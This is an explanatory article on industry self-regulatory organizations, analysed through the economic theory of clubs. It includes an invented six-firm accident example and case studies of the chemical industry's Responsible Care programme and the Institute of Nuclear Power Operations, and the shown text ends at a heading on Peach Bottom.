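# Self-regulatory organizations: industry oversight provided as a club

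## What it means for an industry to provide its own oversight as a club

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, funded by the firms it oversees, that writes rules for them and checks or enforces compliance. In the United States, chemical makers, nuclear plant operators, offshore drillers, electric utilities and securities brokers have all set up bodies of roughly this kind. Several authors have proposed one for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some industry bodies work alone, while others work under supervised self-regulation, in which a government agency must approve the SRO's rules and penalties, or can change or review them. Even where no agency supervises, a public authority may keep the power to act if the club does not, which is usually called a government backstop.

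Some industries have paid for inspections that no law required, even though a firm that pays for its own inspector has an interest in a lenient one. Scholars of regulation call it capture when firms steer their overseer to their own advantage, and in an SRO the firms control the overseer from the start. The economic theory of clubs offers a reason why firms would pay for inspections anyway, and also shows where their interest in strictness ends. That limit matters most to outsiders, meaning the customers, neighbours and wider public whom the industry affects but who do not belong to the club.

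### Public goods, club goods and crowding

A public good is one that many people can use at once and that nobody can be stopped from using. National defence is the textbook case. An army that protects one house in a town also protects the house next door, whether or not the neighbour paid his taxes. The neighbour can therefore free-ride, or benefit without paying. Paul Samuelson, whose papers of the 1950s set out the theory of public goods, took this as a reason for government to provide them. He thought that people would pretend to care less about the good than they really did, so no voluntary scheme could collect the money (Marciano, 2021, *James Buchanan*).

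James Buchanan had more faith in voluntary schemes. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), he pointed out that Samuelson had described two extremes, goods for one person and goods for everybody, and that most of what people share lies in between. For these intermediate goods, the interesting question is how many people should share them.

Buchanan's running example was a swimming pool. A pool may cost too much for one family, so several families split the bill. Each additional family lowers everyone's dues but makes the pool more crowded. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023), a plain-language guide to Buchanan from a Canadian think tank, explains that members must decide at the same time how big a pool to build and how many people to let in. A bigger pool comfortably holds more people, whose dues help pay for it.

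Buchanan's formal step was small. Economists had written a person's satisfaction as a function of the amounts of various goods. Buchanan put next to each good a second quantity, N, the number of people who share it, and he did the same in the function for the person's costs. Write u_N for the change in satisfaction that one more member brings, u_r for the satisfaction from one more dollar, and f_N and f_r for the matching changes in cost. A member is content with the size of the club when

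u_N / u_r = f_N / f_r

Both sides of this condition are normally negative. The left side is the money value of the extra crowding, and the right side is the saving in dues. Suppose a fortieth family would cause each existing member crowding worth $30 a year to avoid, and would save each of them $30 in dues. The club has then reached its best size. A similar condition determines the size of the pool, and both conditions must hold at once.

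A purely public good is best shared by everyone, because each additional user takes nothing away from the others and could help pay for it. Many people can also use a club good at once, at least until it is crowded, but its owners can exclude those who do not pay. Buchanan's pool, for example, needs a fence to keep out nonpayers, so that its members can fund it themselves without a tax.

The number of people involved also affects whether they cooperate. Marciano shows that Buchanan expected people in large groups to free-ride, because each person treats the behaviour of the rest as something he cannot influence. In a small group, people watch and respond to one another, so they may cooperate. An industry with a handful of firms is a small group in this sense, but the people who live downwind of its plants are a large one and cannot easily band together to pay the firms to take more care.

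### What members can keep and what reaches everyone

Members of a swimming club share a pool, but what members of an industry body share is less obvious. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash argue that members of voluntary environmental programmes share the programme's name. Firms in these programmes promise to do more for the environment than the law requires. Most of the cost of membership comes from meeting the programme's requirements, and a small part is fees to its sponsor. Customers, shareholders, neighbours and campaigners cannot see inside a factory, so a credible name helps them tell careful firms from careless ones. Only members may use the name, but everyone benefits from the cleaner air.

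Some precautions pay for themselves. A factory that wastes less solvent, for example, buys less of it. Such savings cannot explain why a firm joins a club, because it could get them on its own. Potoski and Prakash therefore credit the club only with what its members do for the sake of its name. They also consider crowding. The cost per member of building the name falls as firms join, but once every firm in the industry belongs, the name no longer distinguishes any of them.

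Meeting a club's standards can be expensive. Potoski and Prakash cite $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility to set up the system required by ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and have an outsider audit it. The auditors may also find legal violations for which a regulator can then punish the firm.

An oversight body in a dangerous industry offers its members more than the use of its name. It can share inspection findings with members alone, and what inspectors learn about a failing valve at one plant is useful at every plant with the same valve. Membership may also bring better insurance terms, as it does in nuclear power. Where the law requires membership, the body also controls which firms can do business. The benefits of safety, however, are not limited to members, because preventing an explosion at a plant protects everyone in the town, whether or not they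 pay dues.

A club can withhold some of these things from non-members better than others. Reputation is hard to withhold. If the public cannot tell one chemical company from another, non-members benefit from the good name that members built, and members suffer when a non-member disgraces itself. A club can withhold its findings by keeping them secret, but secrecy weakens its reputation. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) lists outside audits, compulsory disclosure of their findings, and sanctions for shirkers as ways to make a club's standards credible. A body that shows its findings only to members gives up the second of these. It may have a decent reason, since a firm that expects publicity or a fine has less reason to be frank with inspectors.

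Governments control both permission to trade and relief from regulation. *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008) examines clubs run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which could offer members lighter regulatory treatment, as no private sponsor can. Members of one EPA club, Performance Track, became a low priority for routine inspections, but the programme had only about 550 facilities after eight years. ISO 14001, a private standard with similar requirements, offered little beyond its name, yet it had about ten times as many members in the United States.

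The EPA did better with an earlier programme, 33/50, which about 1,300 facilities joined. To join, a company only had to write a short letter promising to cut its releases of any one of 17 chemicals by any amount, and the EPA did not check whether it kept the promise. Coglianese and Nash attribute the pattern to politics. An agency that rewards the firms it regulates exposes itself to political attack, so it sets demanding entry requirements for any large reward, and these discourage firms from joining.

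Private sponsors face a similar trade-off. A club that is easy to join tends to attract the firms that most need its good name and least deserve it, a problem known as adverse selection. Strict entry rules protect the club's name but keep out the firms that most need inspecting.

### Six firms and an accident

An invented example shows how far the members' interest reaches. Suppose an industry has six identical firms, and an accident at one costs its owner $10bn. It also costs each of the other five $2bn, because customers are scared off and regulators shut similar plants. The harm that one firm's accident or scandal does to other firms in its industry is called the spillover loss. Outsiders lose $100bn. A safety measure would cut the adopting firm's yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point, say from 3% to 2%.

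| Whose losses count | Loss from one accident | Yearly value of the measure at one firm | Worth $150m a year? | Worth $500m a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm alone | $10bn | $100m | No | No |
| All six firms | $20bn | $200m | Yes | No |
| All six firms and outsiders | $120bn | $1.2bn | Yes | Yes |

Let a be the owner's loss, s the spillover loss to each other firm, n the number of firms, E the loss to outsiders and d the amount by which the measure reduces the risk. The measure is then worth d·a to the owner, d·[a + (n − 1)s] to the club and d·[a + (n − 1)s + E] to society.

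If the measure costs $150m a year, no firm would adopt it alone, because it would get only $100m of protection in return. If all six adopt it, each firm gets $100m from its own lower risk and another $100m from the lower risk at the other five. Each is then $50m a year better off than if nobody had acted, so the firms agree out of self-interest. Most of the benefit still goes to outsiders, who gain $1bn a year for every firm that takes part, though they pay nothing and have no say.

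If the measure costs $500m at each plant, the agreement is no longer worth making, because the six firms would save themselves only $200m, even though the measure prevents $1.2bn of expected loss. The same problem arises at any cost between $200m and $1.2bn. Better management of the club would not solve it, because the members have correctly counted their own losses and the rest fall on other people.

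The club adds value only because an accident at one firm also causes losses at the others. Without those spillover losses, the six firms together would value the measure at $100m, the same as one firm does alone. If customers of the firm that had the accident moved to its rivals, the rivals would profit, and the industry as a whole would have less reason to prevent the accident than that firm's owner has.

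Suppose one firm drops the $150m measure while the other five keep it. The firm saves $150m a year and loses $100m of protection, so it gains $50m. It still benefits from the lower risk at the other five plants, because their owners cannot withhold that benefit. Its decision costs those five firms a total of $100m a year and outsiders $1bn. Every member has the same incentive to drop the measure, and if they all do, it disappears from the industry. To hold together, the club must be able to withhold something worth more than $50m a year to each member. It cannot withhold safety, so it must be able to withhold the name, the findings, the insurance or the permission to trade.

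Liability law changes these calculations. Suppose that courts make the firm that has the accident pay for a further $30bn of outsiders' losses. The owner's loss rises to $40bn and the loss to all six firms to $50bn. One percentage point of $50bn is $500m, so the $500m measure now breaks even for the club. Society's total loss stays at $120bn, since liability only transfers the $30bn from outsiders to the firm. A single firm would still refuse the measure, because it would pay $500m for $400m of protection. A member that dropped it would gain $100m a year, so the club would need stronger enforcement than before. Each firm would now adopt the $150m measure for its own benefit, without a club.

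This assumes the firm can pay. A company worth $20bn cannot lose $40bn, and outsiders bear whatever it fails to pay. The example also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities, which real firms and their critics dispute.

### Crowding, free-riding and the choice of sponsor

All six firms belong to the invented club. Whether a sponsor would want every firm in it depends on who the sponsor is. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) presents a mathematical model that compares governments, industries and environmental groups as sponsors. The clubs in the model certify products, as eco-labels do.

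Many identical firms can each make one unit of a product, either in the ordinary way or in a greener way. Producing at greenness θ costs a firm an extra αθ. The buyer of a green unit gets a private satisfaction f(θ). Everyone, buyer or not, enjoys a public benefit that grows with nθ, the number of member firms times the standard they keep. Buyers cannot see how a firm produces, so no firm would produce the greener way without a club to certify it. Running the club costs each member c(n). This cost falls at first, as more firms share the fixed expenses, and later rises because of Buchanan's crowding, as the club becomes harder to manage and police.

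If anyone may join, firms keep coming until there is no gain left to share:

f(θ) − αθ − c(n) = 0

Such an open club can be the wrong size for two reasons. Firms that join ignore the costs they impose on other members, which tends to make the club too big, while buyers ignore the benefit their purchases bring to everyone else and will not pay for it, which tends to make the club too small. (The free-riders here are buyers, whereas in the six-firm example they were firms.) Even with the best standard, the outcome depends on the weight of the public benefit, which van 't Veld and Kotchen call B. The two errors cancel out at one critical value of B, and the open club is too big below that value and too small above it.

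An industry sponsor maximizes profit per member. It raises the standard until the cost of a little more greenness equals what buyers will pay for it, f′(θ) = α, and it stops admitting firms at the size where the running cost per member is lowest. Neither condition includes the public benefit, so the standard is right only if that benefit is zero, and the club is always too small. If antitrust law forbids the sponsor from turning firms away, new members join until no profit is left, and the industry has no reason to start a club.

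An environmental group sponsoring a club seeks only to maximize nθ, the number of member firms times the club's standard. It admits every firm willing to join, and its choice of standard doesn't depend on how much the public values the result. A government seeks to maximize everyone's welfare, and it can achieve the best possible club if it can tax or subsidize membership. Often, though, it can only set a standard and admit any firm that wants to join. Free entry then uses up the private gains, so the government maximizes only the public benefit and ends up with the same club as the environmental group.

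Van 't Veld and Kotchen conclude that a government constrained in this way should choose who runs the club based on the size of the public benefit, B. If B is small, the government does better to let the industry run the club, and even to waive antitrust law so that the industry can limit membership. If B is large, the government should run the club itself or let environmentalists run it.

By this reasoning, the industry looks like the wrong sponsor in the six-firm example, where outsiders bear $100bn of a $120bn loss, but the reasoning may not carry over from green clubs. Members of a green club earn a higher price for their product, and van 't Veld and Kotchen leave other rewards, such as escaping mandatory regulation, to later work. The members' wish to keep the club small also depends on rewards that shrink with crowding. When the reward is protection from spillover losses, a careless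 firm outside the club can still cost every member $2bn, so members have good reason to want it inside.

Firms may also join and then cheat. In an extension of the model the club catches a cheat with probability q in each period and expels it for good. Expulsion may be the only penalty a voluntary club has, because a member can escape any other by leaving. Honest membership must then bring in a yearly gain of at least

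[(1 − δ)(1 − q) / q] × the yearly saving from cheating

where δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. Put the invented industry into the formula, with an interest rate of 10%. If the club is certain to catch a cheat, membership has to be worth $50m a year, as before. If it catches one year's cheating half the time, the figure is about $55m. With a one-in-ten chance it is about $91m. Weak inspection can work, but only in a club that its members would hate to lose.

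The club also has to commit in advance to its inspections and penalties, as van 't Veld and Kotchen note. Its sponsor is tempted to save money on inspections once every member complies, and to settle for less than expulsion when it catches a violator. One remedy is to have an outside auditor do the inspections.

If buyers can see expulsions, firms know that a club would lose its customers if it grew too large and filled with cheats, so they stop joining before that happens. An industry that cannot legally refuse members may choose imperfect inspection, even though it saves no money, because the risk of a collapse in trust keeps the club small and profitable. If buyers cannot see expulsions, they have reason to trust only a club that inspects perfectly or limits its membership.

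### How oversight clubs differ

Actual industry bodies differ in six respects that bear on who gains from them.

- Who must join. A voluntary member can leave when the duties cost more than the benefits are worth, and the most careless firms may never enter. Compulsory membership, whether a law or an indispensable insurer imposes it, brings them in.
- Who pays. The members of an SRO do by definition, but the formula varies, and so does the power to cut the budget of an inspector who causes trouble.
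- Who inspects. The SRO may use its own staff or hire outside auditors. It may also rely on peer review, the inspection of one member by a team that includes staff of other members. Peers know the work well, and they also know that their own turn is coming.
- What sanction exists. In the invented industry it had to cost a firm more than $50m a year, and a good deal more if inspectors missed most of the cheating. Expulsion from a club that offers little is a light sentence.
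- Who sees the findings. Members, an insurer, a regulator and the public can each put them to a different use, and wider circulation may make the inspected firm less candid.
- What government can do. It may have no role, or it may be able to rewrite the rules, punish a firm directly or take over. Measures in the gap between $200m and $1.2bn are ones that the six firms would never choose for themselves, so outsiders will get them only if a government can order them or if courts make the firms bear more of the loss.

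## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Shares in other chemical companies also lost value (Lenox, 2003, *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*). The industry's reputation was already declining before the leak, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, while the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite these figures along with industry polls in which most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

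A careful chemical company shared the bad reputation of careless ones and could do little about it alone. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (the American Chemistry Council since 2000), the industry's main US trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to follow it. Canadian producers had started a programme of the same name in the mid-1980s. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to a case study by Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

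### Codes without auditors

Responsible Care consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with the local community, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, and the risks of a product after it leaves the factory. They specified what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or using less office paper.

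Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. Jennifer Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) that at first only the consultant who added up the answers saw how individual members were doing. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but a board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a company for this.

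The association had reasons to be lenient with its members. It depended on their dues, and a company that quit would still benefit from its lobbying. Its board consisted of executives from the companies it would have had to punish. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can penalize one another.

Pressure on members grew. From 1994 a company could ask for a visit from a team of chemical industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. In 1996 the association's board set the end of 1999 as the deadline for putting all the practices in place, and began to show one of its committees the names of companies that were behind. Some firms reportedly resigned when the association pressed them to do more. From 1998 members had to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on it. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 member companies on parts of their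 performance, though it planned to circulate the ranking only among members.

### Dirtier members and slower progress

King and Lenox tested the programme using public data. US factories must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the EPA, which publishes them in its Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms. Only 130 of those firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

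King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally release in a given year. They considered a facility dirty for its kind if it released more than this. They scored each firm by averaging across its facilities.

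In 1990 members were dirtier than comparable non-members and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. This is consistent with adverse selection, since dirty firms had more to gain from belonging. They had more to learn from other members and, if sued, could argue that they had followed accepted practice. But many of the 1990 members had joined the trade association before it made the programme compulsory, so the programme cannot have attracted them. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test of adverse selection. They were also dirtier than firms that stayed out, but the relationship was weaker. King and Lenox did not see dirty firms rushing to join or clean ones rushing to leave.

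The other danger is shirking, or moral hazard, in which a firm joins and benefits from the program's name but skips the effort. If members shirked, they would improve no faster than non-members. King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation among comparable facilities. The difference was statistically significant in a model that compared members with non-members, but not in a stricter model that relied on firms that joined or left during the period.

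Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years, so members' slower progress doesn't mean they were getting worse. After 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, the people who benefited most lived near non-members' plants. The figures cannot establish this, because they would also reflect anything else that changed around 1990. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully at the start, and so looked dirtier than they were.

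### Correcting for who joins

A more serious problem with the comparison is that firms choose whether to join. If those that join find pollution hardest to cut, they would improve slowly with or without the programme, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute their slow progress to it. If those that join were going to clean up anyway, the same comparison would make the programme look more effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that King and Lenox's stricter model had little evidence to draw on, because few plants changed membership status.

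Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for circumstances, which economists call instruments, that would push a firm to join without directly changing pollution at the plant under study. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs the company less. Its plant in Louisiana is therefore more likely to become a member plant too, even without local pressure in Louisiana. The method uses only the variation in membership that such outside circumstances explain, and aims to separate the programme's effect from the characteristics of the firms that choose it.

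The instrument is valid only if pollution controls at one plant have no effect on the firm's other plants. A company that copies a cleaner process from its New Jersey plant to its Louisiana plant violates that assumption. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested the instrument and found no evidence that it was invalid, but no test can prove that an instrument is valid.

An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership had no statistically significant average effect on toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms. It found that plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants whose owners did not. The average plant was cutting its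 pollution by 4% a year, so this increase was equivalent to nearly four years of average reductions. The difference between the two versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, but neither suggests that joining made the average plant cleaner.

In the early version, cleaner plants tended to pollute more after joining, while some of the dirtiest plants cut their pollution slightly. The reduction was statistically significant for only about 1% of member plants. A plant with a good record can get worse without attracting notice, especially when it is protected by a good reputation.

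The codes covered more than emissions, and the evidence on accidents is more favourable to the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years and found that taking part improved safety. They used the pressure that pollution rules put on a firm as their instrument, assuming that it has no direct effect on accidents at the firm's plants. This assumption is open to doubt, since a firm that replaces old equipment to meet a pollution rule may also prevent some accidents.

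The contrast makes sense in a club whose members cooperate because one company's failures hurt the rest. An explosion can disgrace every chemical company in the country, while a steady release from a chimney rarely makes the news. Accidents are also expensive for the industry. In their slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the losses from US chemical accidents at $3bn to $5bn a year.

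### Why the club did not collapse

If members could shirk and non-members could benefit without contributing, it is puzzling that anyone kept the programme going. Lenox attributes its survival to differences between firms, which he groups by whether they joined and whether they made the effort.

| | Stayed out | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Made the effort | Loners, who had their own reasons to cut pollution, such as highly visible or foreign firms | Leaders, usually large firms concentrated in chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont |
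| Did not make the effort | Free riders, usually small firms or firms with little chemical business | Laggards, often dirtier firms from dirtier branches |

The leaders had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that protecting it was profitable for them even while others did little. In the invented industry of six firms, no owner of a single plant would buy the $150m safety measure alone. If one company owned four of the six plants, an accident at any of them would cost it $10bn at that plant and $2bn at each of its other three, or $16bn in all. The measure would be worth $160m a year to the company at each plant, so the company would pay for it at all four, whatever the other two owners did.

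Lenox adds that firms may stay in a club because they fear the consequences of its failure, such as stricter regulation. Each firm would be better off free-riding if the programme were sure to survive, but a critical number may recognise that it would fail without them. He also examined this question in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006). The small firms outside the programme were a nuisance, but the leaders could tolerate them because the public paid those firms little attention.

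The argument explains why the club could survive even if it did not work. The laggards kept their memberships and weakened the reputation that the leaders were paying for. Lenox proposes inspecting members and expelling those that fail. He and Nash compared four trade association programmes covering more than 4,000 US firms, and found that the ones that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members. Four programmes are a small basis for a general rule, because they were in different industries and differed in many other ways.

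Responsible Care required chemical makers to check the practices of the distributors who handled their products, and the distributors grew tired of a different inspection from every supplier. Nash recounts how the National Association of Chemical Distributors, one of the stricter associations, set up its own code in 1991 and later made outside audits compulsory. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part, and nine more after it introduced on-site audits in 1998. A distributor that failed to satisfy its suppliers could lose business, so the association had less reason to fear that members would leave over an audit. Nash knew of no study of whether the stricter code improved environmental results.

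### What an audited standard achieved

Like Responsible Care, the ISO 14001 standard calls for good management rather than particular results. Unlike the early Responsible Care, it strongly encourages outside audits, and certified facilities are audited every year. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which were certified by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent out of compliance with air pollution rules.

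On average, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. But facilities with perfect records and those always in violation were among the least likely to seek a certificate. Those with middling records were nearly twice as likely to get one, so a fair comparison has to account for which kinds of facilities joined.

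Potoski and Prakash first estimated each facility's chance of joining from its size, past violations, inspections, emissions and surroundings. They then estimated the effect of a certificate on compliance, adjusting for unmeasured traits that might influence both joining and compliance. With this adjustment, certified facilities spent about 7 percentage points less time out of compliance than they would have without a certificate, or 25 days a year by their estimate.

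Most of that effect appears only after statistical adjustments, which imply that, without a certificate, the facilities that joined would have broken the rules more often than the rest. To support the adjustments, Potoski and Prakash needed a factor that affects whether a facility joins but not whether it complies, and they chose past emissions. They reasoned that US air rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork, so a facility can emit a lot and still obey the law. That is plausible, but a plant with large emissions may also have more equipment and permits, and so more rules to break. The result holds when the model includes a direct effect of emissions on compliance, but the adjustments then depend only on an assumption about the statistical distribution of unmeasured traits.

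Another weakness is that a facility certified late in 2001 counts as certified for the whole two years, most of which came before its certification. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 52 days a year. Even the plain averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's table, which gives 11.4% for the whole sample, although 96% of it was uncertified.

Potoski and Prakash's study of ISO 14001 gives moderate support to the view that a voluntary standard can improve behaviour, but less to the view that audits make the difference. They offer the second view as a conjecture, and their data do not compare audited with unaudited members of the same club. ISO 14001 also had no clear penalty for members who fell short, so it was not a strong example of enforcement. Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with the law, whereas the critics of Responsible Care measured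 emissions.

### Outside certification

The chemical industry accepted outside auditors in the 2000s. When Lenox presented his findings in 2002, an industry spokesman replied that they described an outdated programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted him as saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme required outside verification. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger treat 2002 as the end of the uncertified programme, but *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents, dates compulsory certification for all participants to 2005. The association probably adopted the new rules first and gave members time to meet them.

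King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001, so their results are weak evidence about the certified programme. Judging it requires data from before and after the change. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* follows 1,460 facilities owned by 956 firms from 1995 to 2010, and compares accidents at member and similar non-member facilities before and after 2005. This design controls for lasting differences between the two groups, but it cannot easily separate the effect of the auditors from that of the new management system and security programme, which were introduced within a few years of the audits.

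The protection an audit gives the public also depends on what the auditor checks. The voluntary visits that began in 1994, for instance, checked whether a company had a written plan for chemical spills in transit, but not whether the plan would work. An independent inspector who checked only for a written plan would give the public little more protection.

### What members and neighbours received

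Members received benefits they could not easily have obtained alone. They shared a name that might reduce public hostility and delay new regulation. They could attend the association's workshops, learn from firms with better practices, and cite the programme in court as evidence of care. In 1999, Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates. The association tried to persuade both companies to accept Responsible Care as equivalent, but Ford wanted an independent audit.

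The clearest change for people living near chemical plants was in how companies dealt with them. Nash cites interviews at 16 mid-sized member firms, virtually all of which had involved their employees more in local community relations. Many managers said that talking to the community was the whole purpose of the programme. All 16 firms had also begun to check how their haulers handled chemicals, which matters to people living along the roads they use. If the accident study is right, people near member plants were also safer.

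Neighbours of chemical plants had little access to the information Responsible Care collected. A community member sat on each verification team, but the company owned the report and decided who could read it. A national panel of outsiders advised the association until 2000, when the industry abolished it, and a successor lasted until 2006, according to The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, a critical personal essay. Neighbours could look up a plant's releases in the Toxics Release Inventory, which existed because the government required every large plant to report, whether or not its owner belonged to Responsible Care.

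## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after equipment failed and operators made mistakes. A presidential commission concluded that obeying federal rules was not enough to keep a nuclear plant safe. It recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the auditors of Congress. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

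INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. The NRC is a strong government backstop because it can fine an operator or order a plant to shut down. It does not approve INPO's standards or penalties, however, so the arrangement is not supervised self-regulation.

### Hostages of each other

The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed account of how the nuclear industry changed after Three Mile Island, describes the position of INPO's members. Another serious accident could have turned the public and Congress against nuclear power and closed every plant, including those with spotless records. A small utility with one badly run reactor was as dangerous to the industry as a large utility, whereas leading chemical companies could tolerate small firms outside Responsible Care because the public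 paid those firms little attention. Most utilities also had a regional monopoly in 1979, so they had little to gain from a neighbour's disgrace.

Federal law adds a direct financial cost to this spillover loss. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which dates from 1957, the operator of each large reactor must carry $500m of liability insurance. If an accident anywhere causes more damage than that, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme must help to pay. For one accident, they can owe up to about $158m per reactor plus a 5% surcharge, or about $166m per reactor in all. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, counts 95 reactors in the scheme and is the source of the figures below.

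| Source of compensation | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|
| Liability insurance of the plant that had the accident | $0.50bn |
| $158.0m from each of 95 reactors | $15.01bn |
| Surcharge of 5%, or $7.9m from each reactor | $0.75bn |
| Total | $16.26bn |

The owners of the 94 reactors that had no accident would pay up to $15.6bn of this. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3bn for an accident at another company's plant. Each owner's share depends on how many reactors it has, not on how well it runs them.

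The Act has a mixed effect on owners' incentives to be careful. It spreads the loss from an accident among all owners, so the owner of the damaged plant has less at stake and the others have more reason to watch that owner. It also limits the industry's liability to the same $16.3bn. Outsiders bear the risk of damage above that amount, because Congress would have to decide whether to compensate them. Three Mile Island cost insurers only about $71m in claims and legal costs, far below the level at which other owners would have to contribute today. For most owners, the closure of their own plants is the greater threat, since a working reactor is worth far more than $166m.

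### From the visit to the score

INPO spends about $110m a year, mostly from members' dues, which are based on each member's number of sites and reactors. The chief executives of member companies sit on INPO's board, which approves the dues and chooses the institute's head. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry has no vote. In principle, the executives could easily capture the institute that judges their plants.

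An evaluation compares a plant with INPO's performance objectives and criteria, which cover 15 areas, including operations, maintenance, engineering and training. INPO writes them with the industry's help and makes no allowance for one company's difficulties, such as an agreement with a trade union. They often require more than federal rules do, and each company decides how to meet them.

INPO starts evaluating a plant before anyone visits. Members send INPO operating data every month, and an INPO employee who follows about six plants discusses the results with the plants' managers. INPO uses this information to decide how many people to send to each plant.

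INPO makes a major visit to each plant about every two years, alternating between a full peer review, carried out under the programme of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), and a shorter check called a continuum site visit. A full review has usually involved 18 to 25 people. The basic team for the shorter check has four, including one peer from the industry, and INPO adds more if the plant's performance warrants it. INPO introduced the shorter checks in 2021, partly to spare good plants the burden of a large inspection.

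Members lend INPO many of its inspectors. INPO expected about 650 people on short assignments in 2025. Others stay for 18 to 24 months and make up about a third of its technical staff. A maintenance specialist on loan can therefore examine how another company does maintenance and take home any method that works better.

The team watches people at work, tests control-room crews in simulated emergencies and, where it can, observes the plant while it is refuelling or restarting. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes how reviewers then turn their observations into findings. They discuss each observation until they agree on its importance, and group related ones together. They keep the plant's staff informed as they go, partly to win their confidence. Reviewers rely mostly on their own experience, with no explicit theory of what makes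 a plant safe. This helps them notice the unexpected, but as Wahlström and colleagues point out, it also makes it hard to define what should count as a finding.

INPO scores the plant from 1, which is excellent, to 5, which means that its margin of safety has shrunk substantially. The scores grew out of INPO's annual workshop for chief executives in 1983, when each executive received indicators for his plants, including INPO's judgment of their overall performance. Managers wanted to know more precisely where they stood, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), and the board approved a private assessment after every evaluation.

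The chief executive hears the result in person at a closing meeting, so he cannot easily claim later that his plant manager kept the bad news from him. The team also tells him about worries it cannot yet prove, so that he can act before they affect the plant's performance. INPO expects the heads of other utilities to put pressure on him too, although it treats the details of each plant's evaluation as private.

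INPO shares its evaluations with one outside organization, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, because the insurer's members have instructed it to. The insurer is a mutual, owned by the utilities it covers. A worse score can mean a higher premium, as INPO's president, James Ellis, confirmed in testimony in 2010. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, which reported the testimony, gives no amount, so the strength of this incentive is hard to judge.

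INPO gives more attention to plants that do not improve. It places each plant in one of three levels of monitoring, and plants at the most intensive level generally need a recovery plan and help from other companies. It can also put the most worrying plants under "special focus". If a plant's owner resists, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the owner's chief executive and then to the owner's board of directors. INPO can also call the owner before INPO's own board, where the heads of other utilities sit.

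INPO's last resort is to suspend a member, which it had never done by 2007. INPO wrote that year that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance. This threat is strong in large part because the NRC requires at least $1.06bn of property insurance at every reactor site, so a company without cover could not lawfully keep running its plant. Milder pressure has sometimes worked. World Nuclear News reports that in INPO's first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems.

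### Peach Bottom

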